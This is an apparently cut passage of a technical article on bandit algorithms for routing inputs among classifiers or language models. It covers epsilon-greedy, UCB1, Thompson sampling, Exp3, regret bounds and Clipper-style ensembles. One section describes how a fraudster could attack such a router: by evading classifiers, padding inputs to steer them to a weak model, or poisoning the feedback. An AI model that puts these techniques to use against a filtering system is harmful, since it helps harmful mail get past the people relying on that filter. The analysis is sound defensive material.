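# Multi-armed bandits for choosing among models: routing, robust ensembles and adversarial pressure

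## Background: choosing one model when only its result is seen

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among several options and learns only how the chosen option turned out. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown odds, and playing one gives no information about the others. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the subject to 1933 work on clinical trials, where a doctor must choose between two treatments for each patient and never learns how that patient would have done on the other. Websites later used the same mathematics to choose advertisements and page layouts.

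The options can also be trained models. A company with several classifiers or large language models may want to send each input to just one of them, because every call takes time and money, and to learn from the results which one to use. The router is the component that chooses, its pool is the set of models it can choose from, and each model in the pool is an arm. A bandit algorithm in the router looks for the arm that does best on average. A router can be good at finding that arm without being hard to fool, and vice versa.

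### One round

Take a mail service with three classifiers, A, B and C, each of which labels a message as harmful or harmless. A is right on 95 per cent of messages, B on 90 and C on 85. The service does not know these figures, and it calls only one classifier per message. A round then goes like this:

1. A message arrives.
2. The router picks one classifier. Its selection rule, the bandit algorithm proper, turns the results of earlier rounds into this choice.
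3. The chosen classifier labels the message.
4. An analyst checks the label, and the router receives a reward: 1 if the label was right, 0 if it was wrong. (Much of the theory counts losses instead. The loss here is 1 minus the reward.)
5. The router updates its record of that classifier and of no other.

Suppose A has labeled 40 messages and got 36 right, an average of 0.900, while B has got 8 out of 10 right. The next message goes to A, which labels it correctly, so A's average rises to 37/41, or 0.902. B's average stays at 0.8, whether or not B would have labeled the message correctly.

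This is bandit feedback, or feedback on the chosen arm only. The analyst now knows the true label but still cannot score B and C on this message, because neither classified it. Full feedback, which shows how every arm would have done, would require running all three classifiers on every message, which the router is meant to avoid. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes the same limitation in routers for language models. Once such a router is deployed, accuracy and cost data are available only for the model it called.

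In step 2, the router may use only the records, or it may also use features of the message, such as its length or language. These features are the context, and a router that uses them is a contextual bandit. An arm may be excellent in some contexts and terrible in others, so the algorithm has to learn which arm to choose in each context rather than settle on one (Slivkins, 2019, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*).

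### Exploration and exploitation

The most natural rule is the greedy one, which tries each classifier once and then always calls the one with the best average so far. It can fail permanently within three messages. A has a 5 per cent chance of getting its trial message wrong, which leaves it with an average of 0. If B or C got its own trial message right, that classifier's average stays above 0 however many errors follow, so the router never calls A again. The chance of this happening is 0.05 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.15), or about 4.9 per cent. If the router settles on B, the service makes five extra errors per hundred messages for as long as the filter runs.

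The odds can be much worse, as in a two-armed example from *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a monograph on the theory. One arm always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. After one try of each, the greedy rule abandons the better arm with probability 1/4. The monograph attributes this to the limited feedback. If the router saw every arm's reward in every round, it would keep updating A's average while using B, and would recover from one unlucky start.

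A longer trial helps less than one might expect. If each classifier gets ten trial messages, A still gets two or more wrong about 9 per cent of the time, which puts its average at 0.8 or below. B's average then drifts towards 0.9 as its calls accumulate, while A's stays the same because A is no longer called. A would be called again only if both of the others had a bad run. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), which treats people learning from one another's choices as a greedy algorithm, cites proofs that such failures keep a substantial probability even after many initial samples. According to *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), any rule that allows each arm only a fixed, narrow margin of error around its average will fail in the same way.

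Calling the current leader is exploitation. Calling another arm to learn more about it is exploration. A message sent to C for information has a 15 per cent chance of a wrong label, compared with 5 per cent if it had gone to A, and only later messages benefit. This is a reason to want a greedy rule to work, and *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when it does. For problems with finitely many possible reward patterns, the greedy rule succeeds only if the router starts with enough information about how the arms' averages are related that a worse arm's results reveal that another arm is better. For example, if the service had only A and B, and the router was given that their accuracies add up to 1.85, it could calculate that A's accuracy was 0.95 once B's settled at 0.90.

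Without such knowledge, there is a possible world that matches everything the router sees while it calls B, and in which B really is the best model. Slivkins and colleagues call this a decoy. One example is a world where A is right only 80 per cent of the time. The greedy rule then has some positive probability of staying on B forever. The proof gives a lower bound on this probability, but the bound shrinks exponentially as the number of arms grows, and it shrinks further the closer the decoy's averages are to those of other possible worlds. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that the probability could be quite low. They also find that a greedy contextual router can sometimes succeed, because sufficiently varied inputs lead it to try different models. A router choosing among unrelated classifiers has neither such knowledge nor context to rely on, so it has to explore deliberately. Selection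 rules differ mainly in how they allocate that exploration.

### Regret

Regret measures what the wrong choices cost. Write aₜ for the classifier that the router calls on message t, and ℓₜ(a) for the loss that classifier a has, or would have had, on that message. After T messages the regret is

R(T) = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a)

where both sums run from t = 1 to T. In words, it is the router's total loss minus that of the best single arm on the same sequence of losses.

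Suppose the router has handled 10,000 messages and sent 8,300 to A, 1,000 to B and 700 to C. On average it will have made 415 + 100 + 105 = 620 errors. A alone would have made 500, so the regret is 120. Multiplying each worse classifier's calls by its gap to A gives the same figure (1,000 × 0.05 + 700 × 0.10 = 120). The service cannot calculate this because it doesn't know the losses of the classifiers it didn't call. Researchers use regret to prove properties of a selection rule in advance, and to measure its performance in experiments where every model has been run on every input.

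A router stuck on B has an average regret of 0.05 × T, which grows linearly. Sublinear regret means the total grows more slowly than the number of messages, so R(T)/T goes to zero and the router's error rate approaches that of the best classifier or falls below it. If regret grows with the square root of T, a hundred times as many messages produce only ten times the regret. For example, 120 extra errors over 10,000 messages become 1,200 over a million, so the rate falls from 12 per thousand messages to 1.2.

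The size of the pool also matters. With K arms and bandit feedback, no selection rule can guarantee regret below the order of √(KT) in the worst case. With full feedback, some rules guarantee regret of order √(T log K). Ignoring constants, the difference is small for three classifiers but nearly a factor of five for a hundred.

Regret compares the router with the best single arm in the pool, however bad that arm is. If all three classifiers miss a new kind of fraud, those messages add nothing to the regret, since calling a different classifier would not have helped. A router that uses context well can have negative regret, because it can beat all three classifiers by sending each message to the one that suits it. Low regret also does not limit the harm that one wrongly labelled message can do.

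### What "adversarial" means in "adversarial bandit"

How much a selection rule can guarantee depends on where the rewards come from. In the stochastic setting, each arm has a fixed average reward, and every reward is an independent draw around it, as in the figures above. This assumption soon fails for mail because senders change their wording, and a classifier that was right 95 per cent of the time in January may be right 80 per cent of the time by June. The adversarial setting drops the assumption and allows any sequence of losses. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi compare it to a rigged casino, where the owner sets the payout of every machine at every step, possibly maliciously.

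Sublinear regret is still possible in that casino, provided the router makes some of its choices at random. Slivkins gives the reason in a theorem about deterministic algorithms. An adversary who can predict each choice assigns a loss of 1 to the classifier the router is about to call and 0 to the other two, so the router is wrong on all T messages. Those T losses are spread over three classifiers, so at least one classifier has no more than T/3, and the regret is at least 2T/3.

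The word "adversarial" easily misleads readers who come from computer security. In "adversarial bandit" it means that rewards may be arbitrary, whereas in "adversarial example" it means that somebody has altered an input so that a classifier gets it wrong. An algorithm designed for arbitrary rewards is no defence against altered inputs. If a fraudster finds a wording that fools A, B and C alike, every arm has a loss of 1 and the regret does not rise, so the guarantee still holds even though every such message gets through. If the wording fools only A, the router will move its calls to other models after enough errors, as long as somebody notices the errors.

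An oblivious attacker fixes its behaviour in advance, while an adaptive one reacts to the router's past choices. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that the regret formula is hard to interpret against an adaptive attacker, because model A's losses might have been quite different if the router had called A throughout. Policy regret is a measure that accounts for this.

### Designs that resemble a bandit router

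A fixed ensemble runs all its classifiers on every input and combines their answers by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote. For the mail service, that means three calls per message. The ensemble does not adjust after mistakes, but it avoids the risk of choosing the wrong model.

Many routers choose one model per input but learn how to choose only once. Engineers run the whole pool on the same labelled inputs, train a predictor of which model will do best, and put it into service. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* describes most existing routers for language models this way. According to *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026), collecting all those labels is costly, and engineers often have to label and train again when the queries or the pool change. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025) also finds such routers too static to adapt. All three papers propose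 bandit methods, so they probably emphasise the weaknesses of routers trained only once. One advantage of these routers is that they take no feedback in service, so nobody can mislead them with false feedback there.

Bandits are also used in training. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat 21 kinds of attack on image classifiers as the arms, and a bandit picks which one to train against at each step. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the resulting classifier withstood attacks about as well as one from the best competing method (51.8 against 52.1 per cent average accuracy under attack), and the method used roughly a twentieth of the computing time. It produces a single, more robust classifier, so no router chooses among models when the classifier is in use.

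### Three places an attacker can reach

Someone who wants harmful mail to get through can interfere with the round at three points.

One is the input that the classifier sees in step 3. An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it. For example, the fraudster rewords a message until A labels it harmless. For images, the attacks that Wang and colleagues train against range from tightly limited pixel changes to artificial snow and fog.

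The fraudster can also manipulate the input the router sees in step 2, but only if the router uses context. Suppose the router has learned to send long messages in a certain language to C, the weakest classifier in the pool. The fraudster can pad the text to match, so that the message goes to C, which may miss the fraud without any further trickery. But C reads the same message as the router, so the padding may also make the fraud easier to spot.

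Finally, the fraudster can attack the feedback in steps 4 and 5. If the mail service takes its rewards from a button that users press, accounts the fraudster controls can report A's correct labels as errors. This is called reward poisoning, and it affects more than the current message because every later choice uses the false record. Under the greedy rule, a single false 0 on A's trial message removes A for good, provided B or C passed its own trial.

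An attacker can also mislead the router without falsifying any reports. If the fraudster fools A often enough and the analyst correctly reports the errors, A's average falls, and the router may move ordinary mail to B, which handles it worse.

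## How the selection rule picks the next model

A greedy router can stop using its best classifier after one unlucky trial, so a useful selection rule needs a way to return to models that look worse. Epsilon-greedy, UCB1, Thompson sampling and Exp3 each do this differently. A single record is enough to show how the first three differ.

Suppose the mail service has replaced its three classifiers with new versions whose accuracy nobody knows yet. After 200 messages the router's record looks like this:

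| Classifier | Calls | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 135 | 0.900 |
| B | 40 | 34 | 0.850 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 0.700 |

A leads, but ten calls are weak evidence against C. A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.9 would get seven or fewer of ten right about 7 per cent of the time.

### Epsilon-greedy

Epsilon-greedy is the greedy rule with some random calls mixed in. The router tries each classifier once. Then, for each message:

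1. With probability ε, it picks one of the K classifiers at random, all equally likely.
2. Otherwise it calls the classifier with the highest average.
3. It updates the average of the classifier it called.

With ε = 0.1, the next message goes to A with probability 0.9 + 0.1/3, or 93.3 per cent, because the random pick can also land on A. B and C get 3.3 per cent each, even though B is five points behind and C is twenty points behind on very little evidence.

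If ε stays constant, the router keeps making extra errors for as long as the filter runs, even long after it has identified A as the best model. Assuming, here and below, that the true accuracies equal the averages in the table, a random call adds (0 + 0.05 + 0.20)/3 = 0.083 errors on average. One message in ten gets a random call, so regret grows linearly, by 8.3 errors per thousand messages.

The obvious repair is to shrink ε over time. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that regret then grows only with the logarithm of T, if the router uses

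εₜ = min{1, cK/(d²t)}

where c is a constant and d is a number no larger than the gap between the best arm and the second best. The proof needs a c of roughly 5 or more. For the mail service, with d = 0.05 and c = 5, cK/d² comes to 6,000. The router would therefore pick at random for its first 6,000 messages, which costs about 500 extra errors, and ε would not come down to 0.1 until message 60,000. The service would also have to know the gap before it had measured anything.

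*A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives the schedule εₜ = (K ln t / t)^(1/3), which doesn't require knowing the gap. ε shrinks slowly and, with three classifiers, is still 0.07 at message 100,000. The total number of random calls is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, which is worse than the square root of T.

Nevertheless, a well-tuned epsilon-greedy was almost always the best rule when Auer and colleagues compared several on seven problems with two or ten arms, averaging over 100 runs of 100,000 rounds each. The main exceptions were two of the ten-arm problems, where it wasted random calls by spreading them evenly over many inferior arms. But the tuning used information that a router doesn't have. Auer and colleagues set d to the true gap and searched for a good c separately on each problem, because no single value worked reasonably well on all of them. With a poorly chosen c,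 performance usually fell off quickly. The results are therefore not a reason to use epsilon-greedy in a router that nobody can tune in advance.

### UCB1

UCB stands for upper confidence bound. For each classifier the router calculates a ceiling, roughly the highest accuracy that is still plausible given the record, and it calls the classifier with the highest ceiling. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe the general principle as optimism in the face of uncertainty. UCB1, the version that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer introduced, works like this:

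1. The router calls each classifier once.
2. Before each later message, it computes an index for every classifier i:

   indexᵢ = x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

   where x̄ᵢ is the classifier's average, nᵢ is the number of times the router has called it, and t is the total number of calls so far.
3. It calls the classifier with the highest index and updates that classifier's average and count.

In the example, 2 ln 200 is about 10.6, which gives:

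- A: 0.900 + √(10.6/150) = 0.900 + 0.266 = 1.17
- B: 0.850 + √(10.6/40) = 0.850 + 0.515 = 1.36
- C: 0.700 + √(10.6/10) = 0.700 + 1.029 = 1.73

So the message goes to C, which has the worst average of the three. C's index then falls to 1.71 if it labels the message correctly and to 1.62 if it doesn't. In both cases C gets the next message too.

An index can be as high as 1.73, even though accuracy cannot exceed 1, because the bonus comes from a very cautious calculation. By the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality, the average of n results between 0 and 1 falls short of the true mean by a or more with probability at most e^(−2na²). Setting a = √(2 ln t / n) makes this bound t⁻⁴, which is less than one in a billion at t = 200. A good classifier's index is therefore almost certain to lie above its true accuracy, even if its first results were unlucky. While the router does not choose a classifier,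 ln t keeps rising and so does that classifier's bonus, so the router always returns to it eventually.

The same inequality limits how often the router calls a bad classifier. The router picks C over A only if at least one of three things is true: A's average is far below its true accuracy, C's average is far above its true accuracy, or the router has called C so rarely that twice C's bonus still exceeds the gap between their true accuracies. The inequality makes the first two very rare. The third is no longer possible once the router has called C 8 ln T / Δ² times, where Δ is C's gap to the best classifier. Each of those calls adds Δ errors on average, so C contributes about 8 ln T / Δ to the regret.

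A router that had used UCB1 from the beginning wouldn't have this record, since the rule keeps the indices roughly level. With accuracies of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, level indices after 200 messages would mean about 93 calls to A, 70 to B and 37 to C. This is a lot of exploration. Auer and colleagues also tried a variant, UCB1-Tuned, which replaces the bonus with

√((ln t / n) × min{1/4, V})

where V is a cautious estimate of how much the arm's rewards vary. The indices for the mail service become 0.99, 1.03 and 1.06, so C is still first, but by much less. The variant did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all the experiments, though its inventors could not prove a regret bound for it.

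### Thompson sampling

The third rule, which is the oldest, comes from William Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials. The router calls each classifier with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one, given the results so far. To calculate this, the router keeps a probability distribution over each classifier's possible accuracies.

For rewards of 0 and 1 the convenient choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it gets narrower as the parameters grow. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every accuracy is equally plausible. A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, give the procedure as follows:

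1. Start with S = 0 successes and F = 0 failures for every classifier.
2. For each message, draw one random number θᵢ from Beta(Sᵢ + 1, Fᵢ + 1) for every classifier i.
3. Call the classifier with the largest θᵢ.
4. Add 1 to its S if the label was right and to its F if it was wrong.

After 200 messages, A has the distribution Beta(136, 16), with mean 136/152 = 0.895. B has Beta(35, 7), with mean 0.833, and C has Beta(8, 4), with mean 0.667. The means are a little lower than the averages because the flat starting distribution acts like one extra success and one extra failure. The widths differ a great deal, with standard deviations of about 0.025 for A, 0.057 for B and 0.131 for C.

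If the draws are 0.88 for A, 0.91 for B and 0.74 for C, the message goes to B. Over many repetitions from the same record, A would have the highest draw about 82 per cent of the time, B about 16 per cent and C about 2 per cent. Unlike epsilon-greedy, the rule explores B far more than C, because B is much more likely to be the best. It also does not favour C just because C has had few calls, as UCB1 does.

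The rewards can also fall between 0 and 1. If an evaluator gives a language model's answer a score of 0.7, the router can record a success with probability 0.7 and a failure otherwise, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), Thompson sampling is widely used because it handles many kinds of problems with little computation.

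Thompson sampling also works better than UCB1 when feedback is late. If the analyst checks labels and the router updates its record only at night, UCB1 sends the whole day's mail to C, while Thompson sampling continues to split it 82, 16 and 2. Agrawal and Goyal report earlier experiments in which Thompson sampling was more robust to delayed or batched feedback than competing methods. They suggest that its randomness may be the reason, since a random rule is unlikely to keep repeating an early bad decision during the delay.

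### What the router can expect when accuracies are fixed

For UCB1, the calculation above leads to the following bound on expected regret, where the sums run over the arms that are worse than the best:

8 Σ (ln T / Δᵢ) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δᵢ

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each arm's mean reward stays fixed, so it does not cover a classifier whose accuracy drifts. The arms need not be independent of one another, which is useful for a router because several classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult message. Auer and colleagues also note that an arm's successive rewards need not be independent, as long as the expected reward stays the same whatever came before.

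With gaps of 0.05 and 0.20, the bound is 200 ln T plus about 1. Over a million messages, this is roughly 2,760 extra errors, compared with 50,000 for a router that always uses B. Over 10,000 messages, the bound is 1,840, which is too loose to be useful because a router that always uses B would make only 500 extra errors. Actual performance is much better than the bound. If the indices stay equal, the router sends about 1,900 of those 10,000 messages to B and about 300 to C, which adds around 150 errors.

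How much could a better rule save? Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins answered this in 1985. Consider any rule whose calls to inferior arms grow more slowly than every power of T, whatever the accuracies are. For rewards of 0 and 1, the regret of such a rule must eventually grow at least as fast as

ln T × Σ Δᵢ / kl(μᵢ, μ*)

where μᵢ is arm i's accuracy, μ* is the best arm's, and kl measures how hard it is to tell two accuracies apart from their results:

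kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For the mail service, kl is 0.0122 between B and A and 0.154 between C and A, so the bound is about 5.4 ln T. At a million messages, that is about 74 extra errors, from roughly 1,130 calls to B and 90 to C. These figures are estimates of scale, not a strict minimum, because the theorem concerns the limit of large T. B needs more calls because 0.85 is harder to distinguish from 0.90 than 0.70 is. The proof considers an alternative case in which B is slightly better than A. A rule that works in every case must call B often enough to detect this one.

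UCB1's guarantee of 200 ln T is about 37 times this minimum. Thompson sampling has a stronger proven guarantee. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, gave the first proof that its expected regret is logarithmic, almost eighty years after Thompson proposed it. Their 2012 paper proved a bound whose coefficient of ln T is within a factor of 1 + ε of the Lai-Robbins minimum, for any small ε, plus a constant that grows as ε shrinks. (This ε is unrelated to the one in epsilon-greedy.) KL-UCB, a refinement of UCB1, matches the minimum in the same way. Its index is the highest accuracy q for which n × kl(x̄, q) is no more than about ln t. For the record above, the indexes are 0.96 for A, 0.97 for B and 0.98 for C. C still gets the next message, but no index exceeds 1.

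All of these bounds apply to averages over many runs. A single run of UCB1 can have much higher regret, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that the probability of regret proportional to T falls only as a power of T.

The logarithmic bounds are also uninformative when two models are nearly equal. Suppose there are only two models and one is better by a tenth of a percentage point. Over 100,000 messages, the UCB1 bound allows about 92,000 extra errors, but calling the worse model every time would cause only 100. Other bounds don't depend on the gaps between models. UCB1 and Thompson sampling both have worst-case regret of at most order √(KT ln T). In *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Bubeck and Liu (2013) removed the logarithm for a weaker kind of regret, which is an average over problems drawn from the prior that the algorithm starts with. They proved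 that this average is at most 14√(KT) for Thompson sampling with any prior.

### Exp3

Everything so far depends on accuracies that stay put. Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", makes no such assumption. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced it for rewards that an adversary may choose. The version below, from Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, uses losses between 0 and 1:

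1. Start with an estimated total loss L̂ᵢ = 0 for every model, so that all K models have probability 1/K.
2. For each input, draw one model at random according to the current probabilities pᵢ.
3. Observe its loss ℓ. Add ℓ/pᵢ to that model's estimated total, and add nothing to the others.
4. Recompute the probabilities, with a step size η:

   pᵢ = exp(−η L̂ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(−η L̂ₖ)

Suppose three models, A, B and C, each start with a weight of 1, and the step size is 0.1. The router draws A, with probability 0.333, and A mislabels the message, for a loss of 1. The estimated loss is the loss divided by that probability, 1/0.333 ≈ 3. A's weight falls to exp(−0.1 × 3) ≈ 0.741, while the weights of B and C stay at 1. A's probability falls to 0.741/2.741 ≈ 0.270, and those of B and C rise to about 0.365 each. If A had labelled the message correctly, the loss would have been 0 and no probability would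 have changed.

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often the router calls each model. Suppose A gets 900 of 1,000 messages and is wrong on 10 per cent of them, while C gets the other 100 and is wrong on 30 per cent. The raw totals are 90 losses for A and 30 for C, so C would look three times better only because the router seldom calls it. Dividing by the selection probabilities gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 30/0.1 = 300 for C, which is what each would have lost on all 1,000 messages.

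The estimate of model i's loss is ℓᵢ/pᵢ with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is pᵢ × ℓᵢ/pᵢ = ℓᵢ. The router therefore has an unbiased estimate of every model's loss after each message, including models it did not call. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) presents Exp3 as Hedge, an algorithm for full feedback, run on estimated losses instead of the real ones.

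Dividing by a model's probability makes its estimated loss noisy. If A errs again right after the update above, its estimated loss is 1/0.270 = 3.7, and its probability drops further, to 0.204. For a model with a probability of 0.01, a single error counts as a loss of 100. With a step size of 0.1, that multiplies the model's weight by e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, and the router may not draw it again for a very long time. The original version of Exp3 guards against this by choosing uniformly at random for a share γ of the messages, so that no model's probability falls below γ/K. Auer and colleagues explain that the router might otherwise miss a model that does badly at first and well later.

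### The guarantee for arbitrary losses

If the number of inputs T is known in advance and the step size is √(2 ln K / (TK)), the expected regret of Exp3 is at most

√(2TK ln K)

for any sequence of losses between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the router's choices. With five models and 100,000 inputs, this is √(2 × 100,000 × 5 × 1.609), or about 1,270 extra errors, which is 1.27 for every hundred inputs. If T is unknown, a shrinking step size gives 2√(TK ln K), or about 1,790.

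The guarantee of 1,270 uses a step size of only 0.0025, so a router with this guarantee would change its probabilities much more slowly than the one in the earlier example, which used 0.1. Starting from five equal probabilities, one error lowers the chosen model's probability from 0.200 to 0.198. The router needs hundreds of such errors to form a clear preference, which limits the damage from a misleading run of losses.

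The 1,270 errors come on top of the best single model's own, so if attackers fool even that model 20,000 times, the guarantee allows 21,270. The bound is also an average over the router's random draws. A modified version, Exp3.P, bounds the regret of an individual run, but the price is high: for the same five models and 100,000 inputs, the bound is about 9,080 extra errors with 99 per cent probability. (Exp4, a relative of Exp3, competes with the best of a set of strategies instead of the best single model.)

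A bound of order √T grows much faster than one of order ln T, but the two rest on different assumptions about the accuracy gaps between models. The logarithmic bounds hold the gaps fixed as T goes to infinity. The square-root bound holds at every T, even when the gaps are too small to detect with T inputs. With K = 5 models and T = 100,000 inputs, gaps become too small to detect at around √(K/T), or 0.7 percentage points. Auer and colleagues proved that worst-case regret is at least of order √(KT) even when accuracies are fixed, so the square root isn't caused by the adversary. Against an adversary, Exp3's regret exceeds this minimum by at most a factor of order √(ln K).

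Exp3 is inefficient when the models' accuracies are fixed and the gap between them is large enough to detect. *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits* (2011) compares it with UCB1 on two arms that pay off with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6. In simulations of up to ten million rounds, Exp3's regret was comparable to or lower than UCB1's in the short run and higher in the long run. This is only one problem, but theory also predicts that Exp3 will have higher regret in the long run.

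### How predictable each rule is

Someone who knows the router's record can often predict which model will get the next message. The table gives each model's chance of being picked, in per cent, for the record above and for one with every count ten times larger.

| Rule | After 200 messages | Ten times the record |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | A 93, B 3, C 3 | A 93, B 3, C 3 |
| UCB1 | C 100 | C 100 |
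| Thompson sampling | A 82, B 16, C 2 | A over 99 |

UCB1's history determines its next choice, except in ties, which need a separate fixed or random rule. In the example, the next five messages all go to C, because even if C gets every label wrong, its index stays above the others' until it has had five more calls. A fraudster with access to the record would therefore know that the classifier that looks weakest will read those messages. Without access, predicting the choice is much harder because other people's messages keep changing the record, but that protection comes only from keeping the record secret. UCB1 also lacks the randomness that a router needs to keep its regret low when an adversary sets the losses.

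At the start, all three distributions are flat, so Thompson sampling picks each classifier with probability 1/3. The distributions narrow as evidence accumulates, and once they hardly overlap, the draws nearly always come out in the same order. With a record ten times as long, the standard deviation is below 0.01 for A's distribution and below 0.02 for B's, while their means are 0.05 apart. The randomness comes from uncertainty about how good each model is, so with enough evidence it persists only between models that are about equally good.

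When ε is constant, epsilon-greedy keeps the same amount of randomness, which makes its regret linear. Schedules that shrink ε over time reduce the regret by making the router more predictable.

Exp3's probabilities can also become lopsided when one model is clearly better, though the original version always makes a share γ of its choices uniformly at random. With γ = 0.1 and three models, the favourite's probability never exceeds 93.3 per cent. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that the probabilities are a deterministic function of what the algorithm has observed, so an adversary who has seen the same history can compute them exactly. Hiding only the random draw is enough for the regret guarantee against losses fixed in advance, but an attacker who has found a wording that fools the favourite can still expect it to work most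 of the time.

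## Combining several models and following a change in which is best

A router that calls one model per input and ignores the input's content cannot, on average, beat the best single model. In the first example, the mail service's classifiers A, B and C are right on 95, 90 and 85 per cent of messages. Such a router's chance of a correct label is a weighted average of these figures, so it is at most 95 per cent. The alternative is to run all three classifiers on every message and combine their answers.

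A majority vote is wrong only when at least two of the three classifiers are wrong. If they err independently, this happens on 2.6 per cent of messages, about half A's error rate. But classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult messages. If B misses everything that A misses, and C misses everything that B misses, the vote is wrong whenever B is, which is 10 per cent of the time. The service would then do better with A alone.

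Choosing a model by the content of each message could raise accuracy further. If the three models' errors are independent, at least one model is right on 99.9 per cent of messages. A router that always picked a correct model when there was one would reach that accuracy, but no real router can pick that reliably.

### Clipper's two policies

Crankshaw, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Clipper*, presented an early serving system that offers both one-model selection and weighted combination. A serving system passes an application's queries to trained models and returns their answers quickly, in Clipper's case within about 20 milliseconds. Clipper leaves the choice of models to a policy made up of three main functions, and it comes with two policies built on bandit algorithms:

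| Function | One model (Exp3) | Weighted combination (Exp4) |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Draws one model at random, according to the weights | Calls every model |
| Combine | Passes on the single answer | Averages the answers by weight |
| Observe | Updates the weight of the model it called | Updates every model's weight |

Exp4 hardly faces a bandit problem here. Every model has answered, so the router has full feedback. (If a user reports only that the combined answer was wrong, and there are more than two possible labels, the router still can't score the models that disagreed with it.)

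Crankshaw and colleagues combined five off-the-shelf image classifiers and reduced the error rate by 5.2 per cent in relative terms on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. A reduction of that size would lower an error rate of 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. They note that people work hard for gains this large. They present the figure as a result for weighted averages in general, so it may not show what weights learned online would achieve.

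Learning the weights online can undo the advantage of voting. Suppose the mail service multiplies a classifier's weight by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, each time it makes an error. After 100 messages, with 5, 10 and 15 errors, the weights are 0.61 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.22 for C. A outweighs the other two together, so the weighted vote always gives A's answer, and the error rate rises from 2.6 per cent to A's 5 per cent. With a step size of 0.0025 instead of 0.1, the same thing happens after about 3,850 messages. The usual guarantee for such weights doesn't prevent this, because it only compares the router with the best single model. One remedy is to make the majority vote an arm alongside A, B and C. The router can then learn that the vote is better than A, though it must call all three models whenever it picks the vote.

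Running every model also shows how far they agree. Clipper reports this agreement to the application as a measure of confidence, and the application can use a safe default when confidence is low. Three independent classifiers with the accuracies above would agree on 73 per cent of messages, and about 0.1 per cent of the labels they agreed on would be wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that a label is correct when the models share weaknesses, which an attacker may exploit by crafting an input to fool all of them.

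Combining models takes more computation and adds delay, because the combined answer has to wait for the slowest model. When Crankshaw and colleagues ran ensembles of random forests on handwritten digits, the slowest one per cent of answers took well over the 20-millisecond target, even with small ensembles. Clipper therefore combines the answers that have arrived by the deadline, fills in the missing ones with an average value and lowers the confidence accordingly. In the digit test, missing a few models' answers reduced accuracy only slightly.

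### When the best model fails

Crankshaw and colleagues also tested what happens when a model fails in service. They trained five models of varying accuracy on CIFAR-10 and sent the system 20,000 queries in sequence, with immediate feedback on each. They severely degraded the best model after 5,000 queries and let it recover after 10,000. Both policies first approached the best model's error rate, then shifted away from that model when it failed and gradually returned to it after it recovered. Both ended with a lower error rate than any single model would have had if used throughout.

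A router that ignores the content of queries can beat every model in its pool if the best model changes during the run. For example, suppose the model that is usually best is wrong on 10 per cent of queries normally and 60 per cent while degraded, and the second-best model is always wrong on 15 per cent. Over 20,000 queries, with the usual best model degraded for 5,000 of them, that model makes 4,500 errors and the second-best makes 3,000. A router that switched to the second-best model as soon as the degradation began, and back as soon as it ended, would make 2,250.

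Exp3 does not guarantee anything close to this. Its guarantee is relative to the best single model over the whole run, which would be the one with 3,000 errors, and for five models and 20,000 queries it allows up to 567 more. A router could therefore meet the guarantee without ever returning to the recovered model.

The test simulated a fault, not an attack. Nobody timed the failure in response to the router's behaviour, the other four models kept working, and the router received feedback on every error immediately. Crankshaw and colleagues plot only the average error since the first query. Averaging smooths out sudden changes, so the curves don't show exactly how many queries the router needed to react.

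### Why a long record delays the switch

Ordinary averages make a router slow to notice a change because they give the oldest result as much weight as the newest. Suppose A has labelled 9,000 messages and got 8,550 right, for an average of 0.95, while B's average is 0.90. Then senders change their wording, and A's accuracy falls to 80 per cent. B is now the better model. After n more messages to A, its average is

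(8,550 + 0.80n) / (9,000 + n)

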